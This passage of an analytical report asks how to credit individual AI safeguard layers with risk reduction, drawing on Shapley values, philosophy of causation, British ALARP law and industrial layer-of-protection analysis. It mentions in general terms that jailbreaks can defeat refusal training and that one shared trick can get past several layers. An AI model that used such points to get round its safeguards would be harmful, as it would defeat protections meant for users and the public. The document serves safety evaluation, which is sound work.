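Weitze looks for rules that divide the whole combined effect between two causes and meet four conditions, one of which is that a cause with no effect gets no credit. Every rule that qualifies gives each cause all of its individual effect, plus some fraction of what the two produce jointly. Any fraction from zero to one is allowed, so infinitely many rules qualify.

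The conditions do exclude some rules. Advertisers often give all the credit for a purchase to the last advertisement the customer saw, even though it may have had no influence. A developer could make the same mistake by crediting an access rule with stopping every attack that failed after it was in place. So the facts limit what a layer's share can be but don't determine an exact figure.

Averaging over orders doesn't remove the ambiguity, because Weitze shows that the Shapley value has two versions when one cause affects the other. If the first advertisement makes people more likely to see the second, removing the first might also remove the second. The average depends on whether you let that happen or hold the second one fixed. Likewise, when you remove a classifier, you can either remove the bans that followed from its flags or keep them.

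Even people who agree that causal contribution comes in degrees disagree about how to measure it. Braham and van Hees, in *Degrees of Causation*, argue that the idea has a clear meaning and can be measured with game theory, but they prefer a version of the normalised Banzhaf index to the Shapley value. In the example where refusal training is enough alone and two classifiers only work together, the standard form of that index gives the classifiers 40% between them, while the Shapley value gives them 33%. Only the Shapley value satisfies the axioms behind it, but accepting those axioms is a choice.

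### Bricks and mortar

The best-known argument against dividing credit among interacting causes comes from genetics. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) criticized the idea that a trait such as height can be divided into a part due to genes and a part due to environment.

If two men lay bricks to build a wall, you can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact to produce a single event, assigning quantities to them is "conceptually impossible" unless they are entirely independent.

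Two classifiers that block different attackers are like two bricklayers working on the same wall, whose shares can be measured by counting the bricks each laid. A classifier whose flags lead to bans is more like bricks and mortar, since the wall needs both and neither has a clear share of its own. Redundant layers are a harder case than either. If one bricklayer would have finished the wall alone, counting bricks doesn't show how much lower the wall would be without the other. Similarly, a log of which layer blocked which request doesn't show how many of those requests would have got through without that layer.

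Statisticians usually avoid Lewontin's problem by asking instead how much of the variation in a population comes from each cause. Lewontin objects that the answer holds only for that population, with its present mix of genes and environments. Removing one source of variation can even increase the total variation. If two plant varieties grow to similar heights in most soils but to very different heights in one, growing every plant in that soil makes the heights vary more.

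In Lewontin's view, researchers should study the *norm of reaction*, a table showing the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The table of R(S) is the equivalent for safeguards. Lewontin's example plots real data on how well fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes survive at three temperatures. Many of the lines cross, so the chromosome with the highest survival at one temperature may not have the highest at another.

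Lewontin also warns against inferring that causes are independent from a study that found little interaction between them. Studies usually cover a narrow range of conditions and miss interactions outside it. In the invented example, the interaction between refusal training and access controls is only −5, but the two might interact more strongly against a new kind of attack.

In his 1988 essay *Apportioning causal responsibility*, Sober (2010) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question has an answer in classical physics because Newton's law gives the gravitational force, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force, and the total force is their sum. Sober argues that causes can be apportioned when they add together like this, but not when they interact. Safeguards don't fully meet this condition. A tester may be able to measure what each layer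 does alone, but the separate amounts don't add up to the joint effect.

### What the defenders of causal strength defend

Northcott agrees with much of Lewontin's criticism of the statistics but rejects the conclusion that nobody can assign quantities to the causes of a single outcome. In his invented example, a genetically modified plant with expensive fertiliser grows to 85 units. With average fertiliser it would have reached 55, so the expensive fertiliser contributed 30. With a normal breed it would have reached 80, so the modified breed contributed 5. These figures depend on the comparison, and no single comparison is the correct one, but each figure is still a fact about the plant.

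According to Northcott, genes and environment seem inseparable because people compare each with its complete absence. A plant with no genes has no height, and neither does a plant with no environment, so by that comparison each is responsible for all 85 units.

This is a good defence of measuring how much difference a layer makes, but it doesn't show that the layer has a share of the total. The two contributions of 85 units add up to 170, twice the plant's 85. The classifiers in the invented stack remove 60 units on their own and 25 when added to the other two layers. Both figures are causal strengths in Northcott's sense, measured against different backgrounds. To get a share, someone still has to choose one or combine them.

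Some philosophers go further and deny that causation comes in degrees, at least for particular events. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, describe a forest fire that starts when lightning hits a tree. Oxygen was more necessary than the lightning, because a careless smoker might have started the fire without the lightning. The lightning was closer to being sufficient, since forests always contain oxygen and rarely burn. Different theories measure degrees of causation by necessity, by sufficiency or by something else, and they rank the causes differently.

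A safeguard's leave-one-out contribution roughly measures how necessary it is, and its solo contribution roughly measures how sufficient it is. Refusal training has a leave-one-out contribution of 5 and a solo contribution of 60, while access controls have 15 and 10. Refusal training is therefore less necessary than access controls but much more sufficient, and there is no further fact about which contributed more.

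Baron and colleagues make the same point about their own paper. One author might have supplied the idea, another most of the hours and a third most of the words. Anyone who asks who contributed more has to specify whether they mean ideas, hours, words or something else. Baron and colleagues recommend using these specific measures directly instead of treating one of them as *the* degree of causation.

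They limit this argument to particular events, and find it plausible that, for example, smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity in a whole population. A year's risk from many possible attackers is closer to the population case, so their argument doesn't rule out comparing the strengths of layers. But their practical advice still applies. A developer can report that removing the classifiers would raise the risk by 25 without presenting that number as the classifiers' share of the credit.

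The philosopher Alex Kaiserman, whom they quote, would keep several measures of degree and says none is better than the others except for particular purposes. For someone assessing safeguards, his view differs from theirs mainly in vocabulary.

### Well defined, conventional or undefined

Whether a layer has a share of its own therefore depends on the stack. There are three possible verdicts.

Each layer has a well-defined share if the layers don't interact on the scale that suits the question. Suppose one classifier blocks only biological misuse and removes 45 units of expected harm, and another blocks only hacking and removes 20. If no attacker switches from one kind of misuse to the other, the classifiers remove 45 and 20 units whichever is added first, so leave-one-out, sequential and Shapley figures agree. If blocked biological attackers take up hacking instead, the layers interact and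 the figures no longer agree.

The shares *depend on a convention* if every combination has a known risk but the layers interact. For example, SAFESHIELD measured attack success, which stands in for risk here, under all four combinations of its input and output checks. The input check's credit can be anything from 6.5 to all 16.25 percentage points of the reduction, and the output check gets the rest. Testing more prompts would make both ends of that range more precise, but it wouldn't determine where in the range the credit falls. Once somebody chooses and states a rule, each check has an exact share under that rule.

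The shares are *undefined* if the rule for dividing credit uses the risk of a combination of layers that has no determinate risk. Refusal training's share is usually undefined for a frontier model, because many different models could count as the same model without refusal training. The developer can choose one of them as a stand-in, but the share is then a matter of convention, and readers need to know which model the developer chose.

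One stack can contain more than one of these cases. Suppose the developer of the invented stack can specify what it means to drop the classifiers or the access controls, but has no clear way to specify what it means to drop refusal training. The four combinations that include refusal training then have definite risks of 40 with refusal training alone, 25 with classifiers added, 35 with access controls added, and 10 with both. These figures are enough to divide the 30-unit reduction from 40 to 10 between the classifiers, which get 15 to 25 units, and the access controls, which get 5 to 15. Only the credit for refusal training is undefined.

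### Reporting the overlap

A developer doesn't have to divide the joint effects at all. Lee and Wu list the interaction between two causes of disease as a separate item. They attribute deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan as follows:

| Cause | Share of deaths |
|---|---:|
| Smoking, without any interaction | 19.7% |
| Chewing betel quid, without any interaction | 18.5% |
| Interaction between the two | 27.1% |
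| Neither | 34.7% |

The items add up to 100%, and a reader can calculate the effect of removing one cause. If nobody chewed betel quid, its own 18.5% and the interaction would disappear, preventing 45.6% of the deaths. If Lee and Wu had split the interaction equally, the table would have shown about 32% for betel quid and hidden the larger effect. They leave open how the two causes should share the interaction.

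Such a list is harder to read when layers overlap. For the invented stack, it would show 67% of the 90 units for refusal training, 67% for the classifiers and −50% for their interaction, along with four smaller items. The number of items also grows quickly, from seven for three layers to 1,023 for ten.

Lee and Wu have a shortcut for long lists of causes. It calculates all the interactions from the causes' separate fractions, assuming that the causes multiply each other's effects and that people's exposures are independent. For five causes of cancer of the oesophagus, the separate fractions add up to 115.8%, and the method assigns 41.9% to the causes individually, 32.7% to interactions and 25.4% to everything else. A developer that used this method would have to assume that its layers act independently, which is usually what it needs to find out.

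Weitze recommends reporting the range of shares that a cause could receive. The range shrinks to a single value when there are no joint effects, so its width shows how much the share depends on the rule for dividing credit. The ranges are wide in one experiment that Weitze re-analyses but narrow in another, on early-childhood programmes, because its design removed most of the joint effects.

In the invented stack, a layer's credit depends on the order in which the layers are considered. Across all orders, it ranges from 5 to 60 for refusal training, 15 to 75 for the classifiers and 5 to 25 for access controls. Weitze's proof covers only two causes, and with three layers the range also depends on which rules for dividing credit are allowed. If the members of each group can split its dividend in any proportions, the classifiers could get as little as 10 and access controls as little as zero.

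Ranges like these are accurate but easy to misread. Better tests wouldn't narrow a range of 5 to 60, though it looks like a margin of error. The layers also can't all be at the top of their ranges, since 60, 75 and 25 add up to 160. Readers learn much more about how the layers work from the two facts behind the first range, that refusal training removes 60 alone and 5 when added last.

Crediting overlapping layers as a group often gives much narrower ranges. As one layer, refusal training and the classifiers remove 75 units alone and 80 when added to access controls, while access controls remove 10 alone and 15 when added to the pair. The rules therefore differ by only 5 units, compared with 55 or more when refusal training and the classifiers are credited separately. Grouping also removes the problem of the split classifiers, because two programs credited as one group receive the same total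 however many parts an auditor counts.

Grouping works best when most of the interaction is inside the group. Pairing the classifiers with access controls leaves a range of 30 to 85 for the pair and 5 to 60 for refusal training, because the large overlap is between the pair and refusal training. In the seven-safeguard stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, the guard model overlapped so much with the other six safeguards that the only sensible group might be the whole stack.

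Group credit doesn't show what each member contributes, so a developer should also report what each one does with and without the other. For the invented stack, the developer could report that refusal training and the classifiers together remove 75 to 80 units of risk, and that either alone removes 60. It could add that, with access controls in place, losing refusal training raises risk by 5 units and losing the classifiers raises it by 25.

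## Per-layer figures in decisions about safeguards

Most decisions about safeguards are choices between particular stacks. Someone who knows which stacks are under consideration can compare their remaining risks directly, without working out each layer's share of the total. In the invented stack of refusal training (T), classifiers (C) and access controls (A), the decisions and the figures they need are:

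| Decision | Figure needed | In the invented stack |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to drop one layer | Its leave-one-out contribution | 5 for T, 25 for C, 15 for A |
| Whether to add one layer | Its sequential contribution after the present stack | 15 for A, if T and C are in force |
| Which design to build | v(S) for each candidate combination | 75 for T + C, 85 for C + A, 90 for all three |
| Whether the stack is safe enough | The total remaining risk | 10 |
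| How to share a cost or a bonus | A rule that the parties accept, such as the Shapley value | 33.3 for T, 43.3 for C, 13.3 for A |

If a regulator sets a limit of 12 units, the full stack passes with 10 and C + A fails with 15, no matter how anyone divides the credit. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), a handbook for companies that run offshore platforms, suggests this kind of limit on the yearly risk of death, at 1 in 1,000 for any worker and 1 in 10,000 for any member of the public.

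An auditor still has to check whether the 10 is right, and leave-one-out contributions help show where to focus the testing. Losing the classifiers to a new attack would raise the risk by 25, while losing refusal training would raise it by only 5, so the classifiers should get more of the testing unless one attack could defeat both.

A safety team deciding where to spend its next month needs to know how much further each option would reduce the risk, and that figure isn't in the table. Suppose a month on refusal training would lower the remaining risk from 10 to 7, and a month on the classifiers would lower it from 10 to 9. The team should work on refusal training, even though the classifiers have the larger leave-one-out contribution and the larger Shapley value.

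Only the last decision in the table requires dividing the total. If three teams are to share a bonus, they should choose the rule for dividing credit before anyone measures the layers, because afterwards each team could argue for the rule that favours its own layer.

### Three layers that each cost too much

Suppose each layer costs 28 a year and removing a unit of risk is worth 1. The leave-one-out contributions are 5, 25 and 15, so each layer costs more than the value of the risk reduction it adds to the other two. A manager who reviewed the layers separately could decide to drop all three, which would save 84 and bring back 90 units of risk.

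Each comparison is correct as long as the other two layers stay. The mistake is to act on all three at once. Comparing whole combinations avoids it:

| Layers in force | Risk reduction | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 60 | 28 | 32 |
| C | 60 | 28 | 32 |
| A | 10 | 28 | −18 |
| T + C | 75 | 56 | 19 |
| T + A | 65 | 56 | 9 |
| C + A | 85 | 56 | 29 |
| T + C + A | 90 | 84 | 6 |

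The full stack is slightly better than no safeguards, but refusal training alone or the classifiers alone would be much better value.

The manager could also have found this by dropping one layer at a time and measuring again after each change. Without refusal training, access controls add 25, still less than they cost, so the manager drops them next. The classifiers are the only layer left and remove 60, so they stay. Whichever layer the manager drops first, this procedure ends with T alone or C alone.

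Shapley values lead to a worse choice. T and C have Shapley values above 28 and A has one below it, so a manager who kept every layer whose Shapley value exceeded its cost would choose T + C, for a net benefit of 19. Solo contributions lead to the same pair. By either measure, T and C are each worth their cost, but they overlap too much to justify paying for both.

A developer can miss the best design even if it measures again after each step. If each layer costs 20 instead of 28, the best combination is classifiers and access controls (C + A), with a net benefit of 45. A developer that starts with refusal training has a net benefit of 40. Adding classifiers would remove only 15 more units and adding access controls only 5, so neither addition justifies its cost. To find the better design, the developer has to consider replacing refusal training with the other two layers.

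### When a cost is grossly disproportionate

Valuing a unit of risk at 1 makes it acceptable to leave 40 of the 100 units in place. British safety law is stricter, because it can require a measure that costs more than its benefit is worth.

The test comes from the 1949 case *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether securing the roof and sides of a mine road was "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner could escape liability by showing that the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

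The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies this test when it judges whether a company has reduced risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The company can rule out a measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk reduction. Whether the company can afford the measure is irrelevant.

The courts have never defined "gross", and HSE has no formula for it. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. For risks to workers, costs could be up to three times the benefit. For risks to the public, the factor was 2 for low risks and 10 for high ones.

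HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth about £9,300 in 2003 prices. If a factor of 10 is applied to that benefit, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

Now suppose that two measures would each eliminate the explosion risk for £90,000. Each passes the test if the company considers it alone, but once either is in place, the other has nothing left to prevent. Oil & Gas UK warns that an expensive measure may be reasonably practicable alone but not after a company has installed a cheaper one. In such cases, it suggests considering how certain each measure's effect is and whether the measure prevents the accident or only limits the damage.

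### One test, three different stacks

The regulators wrote their guidance for factories, oil platforms and nuclear plants, so it applies to AI safeguards only by analogy. But the invented stack shows what can happen when a developer applies a factor of 3 to one layer at a time. A layer that costs 28 passes if it removes at least 28/3, or about 9.3 units, beyond what the accepted layers already remove.

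| Order considered | Further risk each layer would remove | Layers accepted | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---:|
| C, A, T | 60, 25, 5 | C + A | 15 |
| T, C, A | 60, 15, 15 | T + C + A | 10 |
| T, A, C | 60, 5, 15 | T + C | 25 |

Of the other three orders, two lead to the full stack and one leads to C + A. The developer has the same layers, costs and measurements every time, but the final risk is 10, 15 or 25 depending on the order.

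The developer ends up with T + C because it stops too early. It rejected access controls when they would have added only 5, but they would add 15 once the classifiers are running, so a second pass would adopt them. Considering C and A as a pair would also have worked, since together they remove 30 units for 56. Further passes would not change the C + A result, because refusal training would still cost 5.6 times what it adds.

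With a factor of 10, any layer that removes at least 2.8 units passes, and the result is the full stack whatever the order of the layers. A developer worried about mass-casualty misuse could argue for that factor, since HSE reserves it for high risks to the public.

Uncertainty can also decide the outcome. HSE warns in its checklist that the inputs to such an analysis may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. If a measure's cost exceeds the limit by less than that factor, HSE doesn't find the case against it compelling unless the analysis already used the extreme value. Refusal training's ratio of 5.6 is less than twice the limit of 3. If the layer removed 15 units instead of 5, its ratio would fall below the limit.

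### Combinations under the British guidance

HSE expects a company with several acceptable choices to adopt "the option, or combination of options" that leaves the least risk, provided the costs aren't grossly disproportionate. It measures both risk and cost from the present situation. A developer with no safeguards would pay 84 for the full stack and remove 90 units of risk, so on a literal reading of HSE's rule it has to install all three layers. A developer that already has C + A would pay 28 to remove 5 more units and could refuse to add the third layer.

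On the literal reading, the full stack passes because the other two layers are such good value, even though refusal training costs 5.6 times what it adds to C + A. In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, revised in October 2025, the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects companies to document partial options and combinations, and its inspectors look for analyses that begin with the safest option.

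One way to do this is to start with the full stack and justify each layer left out. Leaving out refusal training saves 28 and adds 5 units of risk, which the developer can justify with a factor of 3. Leaving out access controls as well would save another 28 but add 25 units of risk. That saving is far from grossly disproportionate to the added risk, so the developer stops at C + A. Comparing all eight combinations with each unit of risk valued at 3 also favors C + A, which has a net benefit of 199, compared with 186 for the full stack.

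This seems the better use of the test because it doesn't depend on the order in which the layers are listed, though it requires figures for whole combinations of layers.

ONR wants an ALARP case to rest mainly on qualitative argument and doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis alone. A company also can't use such an analysis to reject accepted good practice unless it has an alternative that works at least as well. According to HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases*, the regulator gives sound engineering more weight than arguments about failure probabilities when the consequences could be severe. If refusal training became accepted good practice for AI models, a developer couldn't justify omitting it just because its leave-one-out contribution was small.

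The British method fits AI safeguards badly in one respect, because HSE counts costs to the company, including lost production, but not costs to other people. A classifier's main drawback may be the legitimate work it blocks. If it blocked a security analyst's work for an afternoon, the method would count that loss only if the developer lost business as a result. The method would therefore understate the drawbacks of an overcautious classifier.

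### Keeping a layer that nobody would have to add

Suppose a developer has the full stack and a new jailbreak defeats its refusal training. Repairing the layer would cost 28 and remove 5 units of risk. If the developer had never had refusal training, it could decline to add it under a factor of 3.

Oil & Gas UK calls this kind of argument "reverse ALARP" and rejects it. A company can't refuse to repair a safety measure by showing that the repair costs too much for the benefit. Because the company already installed the measure, Oil & Gas UK treats repairing it as good practice. The company can leave the measure out if the original reason for it has gone, such as when the hazard no longer exists.

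HSE allows companies to relax safeguards when circumstances change, provided the risk remains as low as reasonably practicable. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a circular that HSE has since withdrawn, was stricter. In it, HSE expected relaxations to be exceptional and gave as examples a substance that proved far less toxic than previously thought and a large fall in the number of people at risk.

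A rule against reverse ALARP makes it harder to dismantle a stack through a series of omissions that each look minor on the assumption that the other layers will remain. But it makes a developer's obligations depend on its history. A company that began with refusal training has to keep repairing it, while a competitor that began with classifiers and access controls never has to add it. If the two companies have the same risks and costs, it is hard to see a safety reason for treating them differently.

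### Crediting only independent layers

Chemical plants and oil platforms also have several layers of protection, and their engineers routinely quantify how much each one reduces risk. They can do this because they credit only layers they judge to be independent. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, describes the method, *layer of protection analysis*, as allocating a risk reduction factor to each independent layer.

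Suppose a dangerous rise in pressure is expected at a plant once every ten years. An automatic shutdown system fails in one of every 100 such rises, and so does a relief valve, so each has a risk reduction factor of 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together in one of every 10,000 rises, and an accident is expected once every 100,000 years. If the plant had only the relief valve and needed the same protection, any new shutdown system would need a factor of 100.

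The factors multiply, so each layer gets the same credit in any order, as long as everyone uses the proportional scale. The engineers avoid dividing an overlap by refusing to credit it twice. To count as independent, a layer usually has to be able to stop the accident by itself, without relying on another credited layer or on the equipment that started the trouble. Engineers also need a way to check that it works. If two layers share an essential part, they may count as one.

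That rule is hard to follow when several layers share a controller. *Optimal SIL Allocation to the Safety Functions Implemented over Layers of Protection* (Alijagic, 2025) considers gas leaks on oil and gas installations. One layer isolates the leaking equipment and switches off anything that might ignite the gas. If that fails, another releases the pressure and starts the firewater pumps and sprinklers. Both depend on the same controller. If the controller fails once in 10,000 demands, the two layers together can't reduce the risk more than 10,000-fold, however good their other parts are.

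Even a rare shared failure can cause most of the cases where two layers fail together. If two layers each fail 1% of the time, and do so independently, together they reduce the risk 10,000-fold. But if a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared controller that fails once in 1,000 demands, both layers fail together about 0.108% of the time, and the combined factor drops to about 925. Testing either layer alone would still show a failure rate of 1%.

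An event that one layer is supposed to handle can also disable the next layer. The foreword to *DiD-PSA* (Hellström, 2015), a report for Sweden's nuclear regulator, describes such a case at the Forsmark power plant. A disturbance on the external electricity grid got past the level of defence that should have kept the plant running normally, then caused failures in the power supply for the safety systems.

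### Whether AI layers would qualify

Refusal training and classifiers have no shared controller, but they receive the same prompt, so one trick may defeat both. If 2% of attempts use a trick that gets past every layer, the layers cannot reduce the risk more than fiftyfold, however many there are. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason, but only attacks on both layers together can show how well the separation worked.

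Attackers also adapt to safeguards, unlike physical hazards such as high pressure in a pipe. An attacker who finds that the classifiers miss a certain encoding will use it every time, so the share of attempts a layer stops can change even if the layer stays the same. Alijagic also warns that layer of protection analysis examines one cause and one consequence at a time and may overlook some scenarios. An analysis of AI safeguards could miss an important jailbreak because nobody has invented it yet.

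In the invented stack, treating every layer as independent would give a remaining risk of 100 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 14.4. The true figure is 10, so the estimate looks cautious, but it contains two errors that partly cancel. Leaving out the overlap between refusal training and the classifiers makes the risk look too low, while leaving out how access controls improve the classifiers makes it look too high, by a larger amount.

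A strict engineer would credit either refusal training or the classifiers, but not both. The rule that bans flagged accounts would get no credit, because it relies on the classifiers. The identity check at sign-up might get credit, since it removes about a tenth of the risk with or without refusal training. The estimate would then be 100 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 36, more than three times the true risk. A developer could use that as a cautious upper figure, but it would omit much of the stack's risk reduction.

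Some AI safeguards may be closer to independent of each other, such as a hardware key that protects an account and a classifier that reads its requests. But to show this for a whole stack, a developer would have to test the layers together against attackers who can adapt. That test would also measure how often attacks get past the whole stack, which is what multiplying the per-layer figures was supposed to estimate.

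### What developers credited in 2026

In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges the chemical and biological risk that remains with all protections in place, without attributing a share of the risk reduction to each one. The remaining risk is the right quantity for deciding whether to release the model, but outsiders can't tell from it how wrong the judgement would be if one protection failed.

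Anthropic and OpenAI also report how well their models behave without the classifiers. Multiplying a model's failure rate by a classifier's miss rate is not a reliable way to estimate the risk of the whole stack, because the model and the classifier may fail on the same prompts.

OpenAI comes closer to crediting a layer when it compares GPT-5.6 Sol with and without its system-level guardrails. Measured by completion rates, the guardrails' leave-one-out contribution is 85 percentage points for proof-of-concept exploits and 0.5 points for the more aggressive requests. OpenAI uses the comparison to show what vetted defenders gain from wider access, and it suits that purpose, but neither difference is a share of the total protection.

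### What to publish with a per-layer figure

A developer that publishes a figure for one layer should include enough detail for readers to tell which decisions it can inform. Results from the invented stack and from real tests show how much each detail can matter:

| Detail to state | How much it can change the figure |
|---|---|
| Combinations tested | Refusal training removes 60 units alone and 5 when added last |
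| Meaning of "off" | Switching off BARBICAN's arbitrator changed 12 decisions or 674 |
| Attacker | Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model cut attack success by 0.71 against one automated attack and by 0.03 against another |
| Model | The same image-reading guard cut attack success by 58 points on Pixtral-12B and 6 points on Qwen3-VL-8B |
| Scale | Refusal training's Shapley share is 37% in absolute terms and 29% on a logarithmic scale |
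| Rule | The classifiers get from 15 to 75 units, depending on the order |
| Uncertainty | Two successes in 200 attempts fit a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6% |

All of this can fit in a few lines, as in this invented example: "We tested the March version of the model with refusal training and access controls in place. Switching off the classifiers, so that requests went straight to the model, raised the attack success rate from 1.0% to 3.5%. Testers could revise their prompts and made 2,000 independent attempts against each stack. The 95% interval for the rise is 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points."

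That statement gives the classifiers' leave-one-out contribution on an absolute scale, which would help anyone deciding whether to keep them, but it doesn't give their share of the protection. If the developer also wants to publish a Shapley value, it should publish the result for every combination of safeguards used in the calculation and mark any result it estimated instead of measuring. Readers who prefer another rule or face a different decision can then calculate their own figures.
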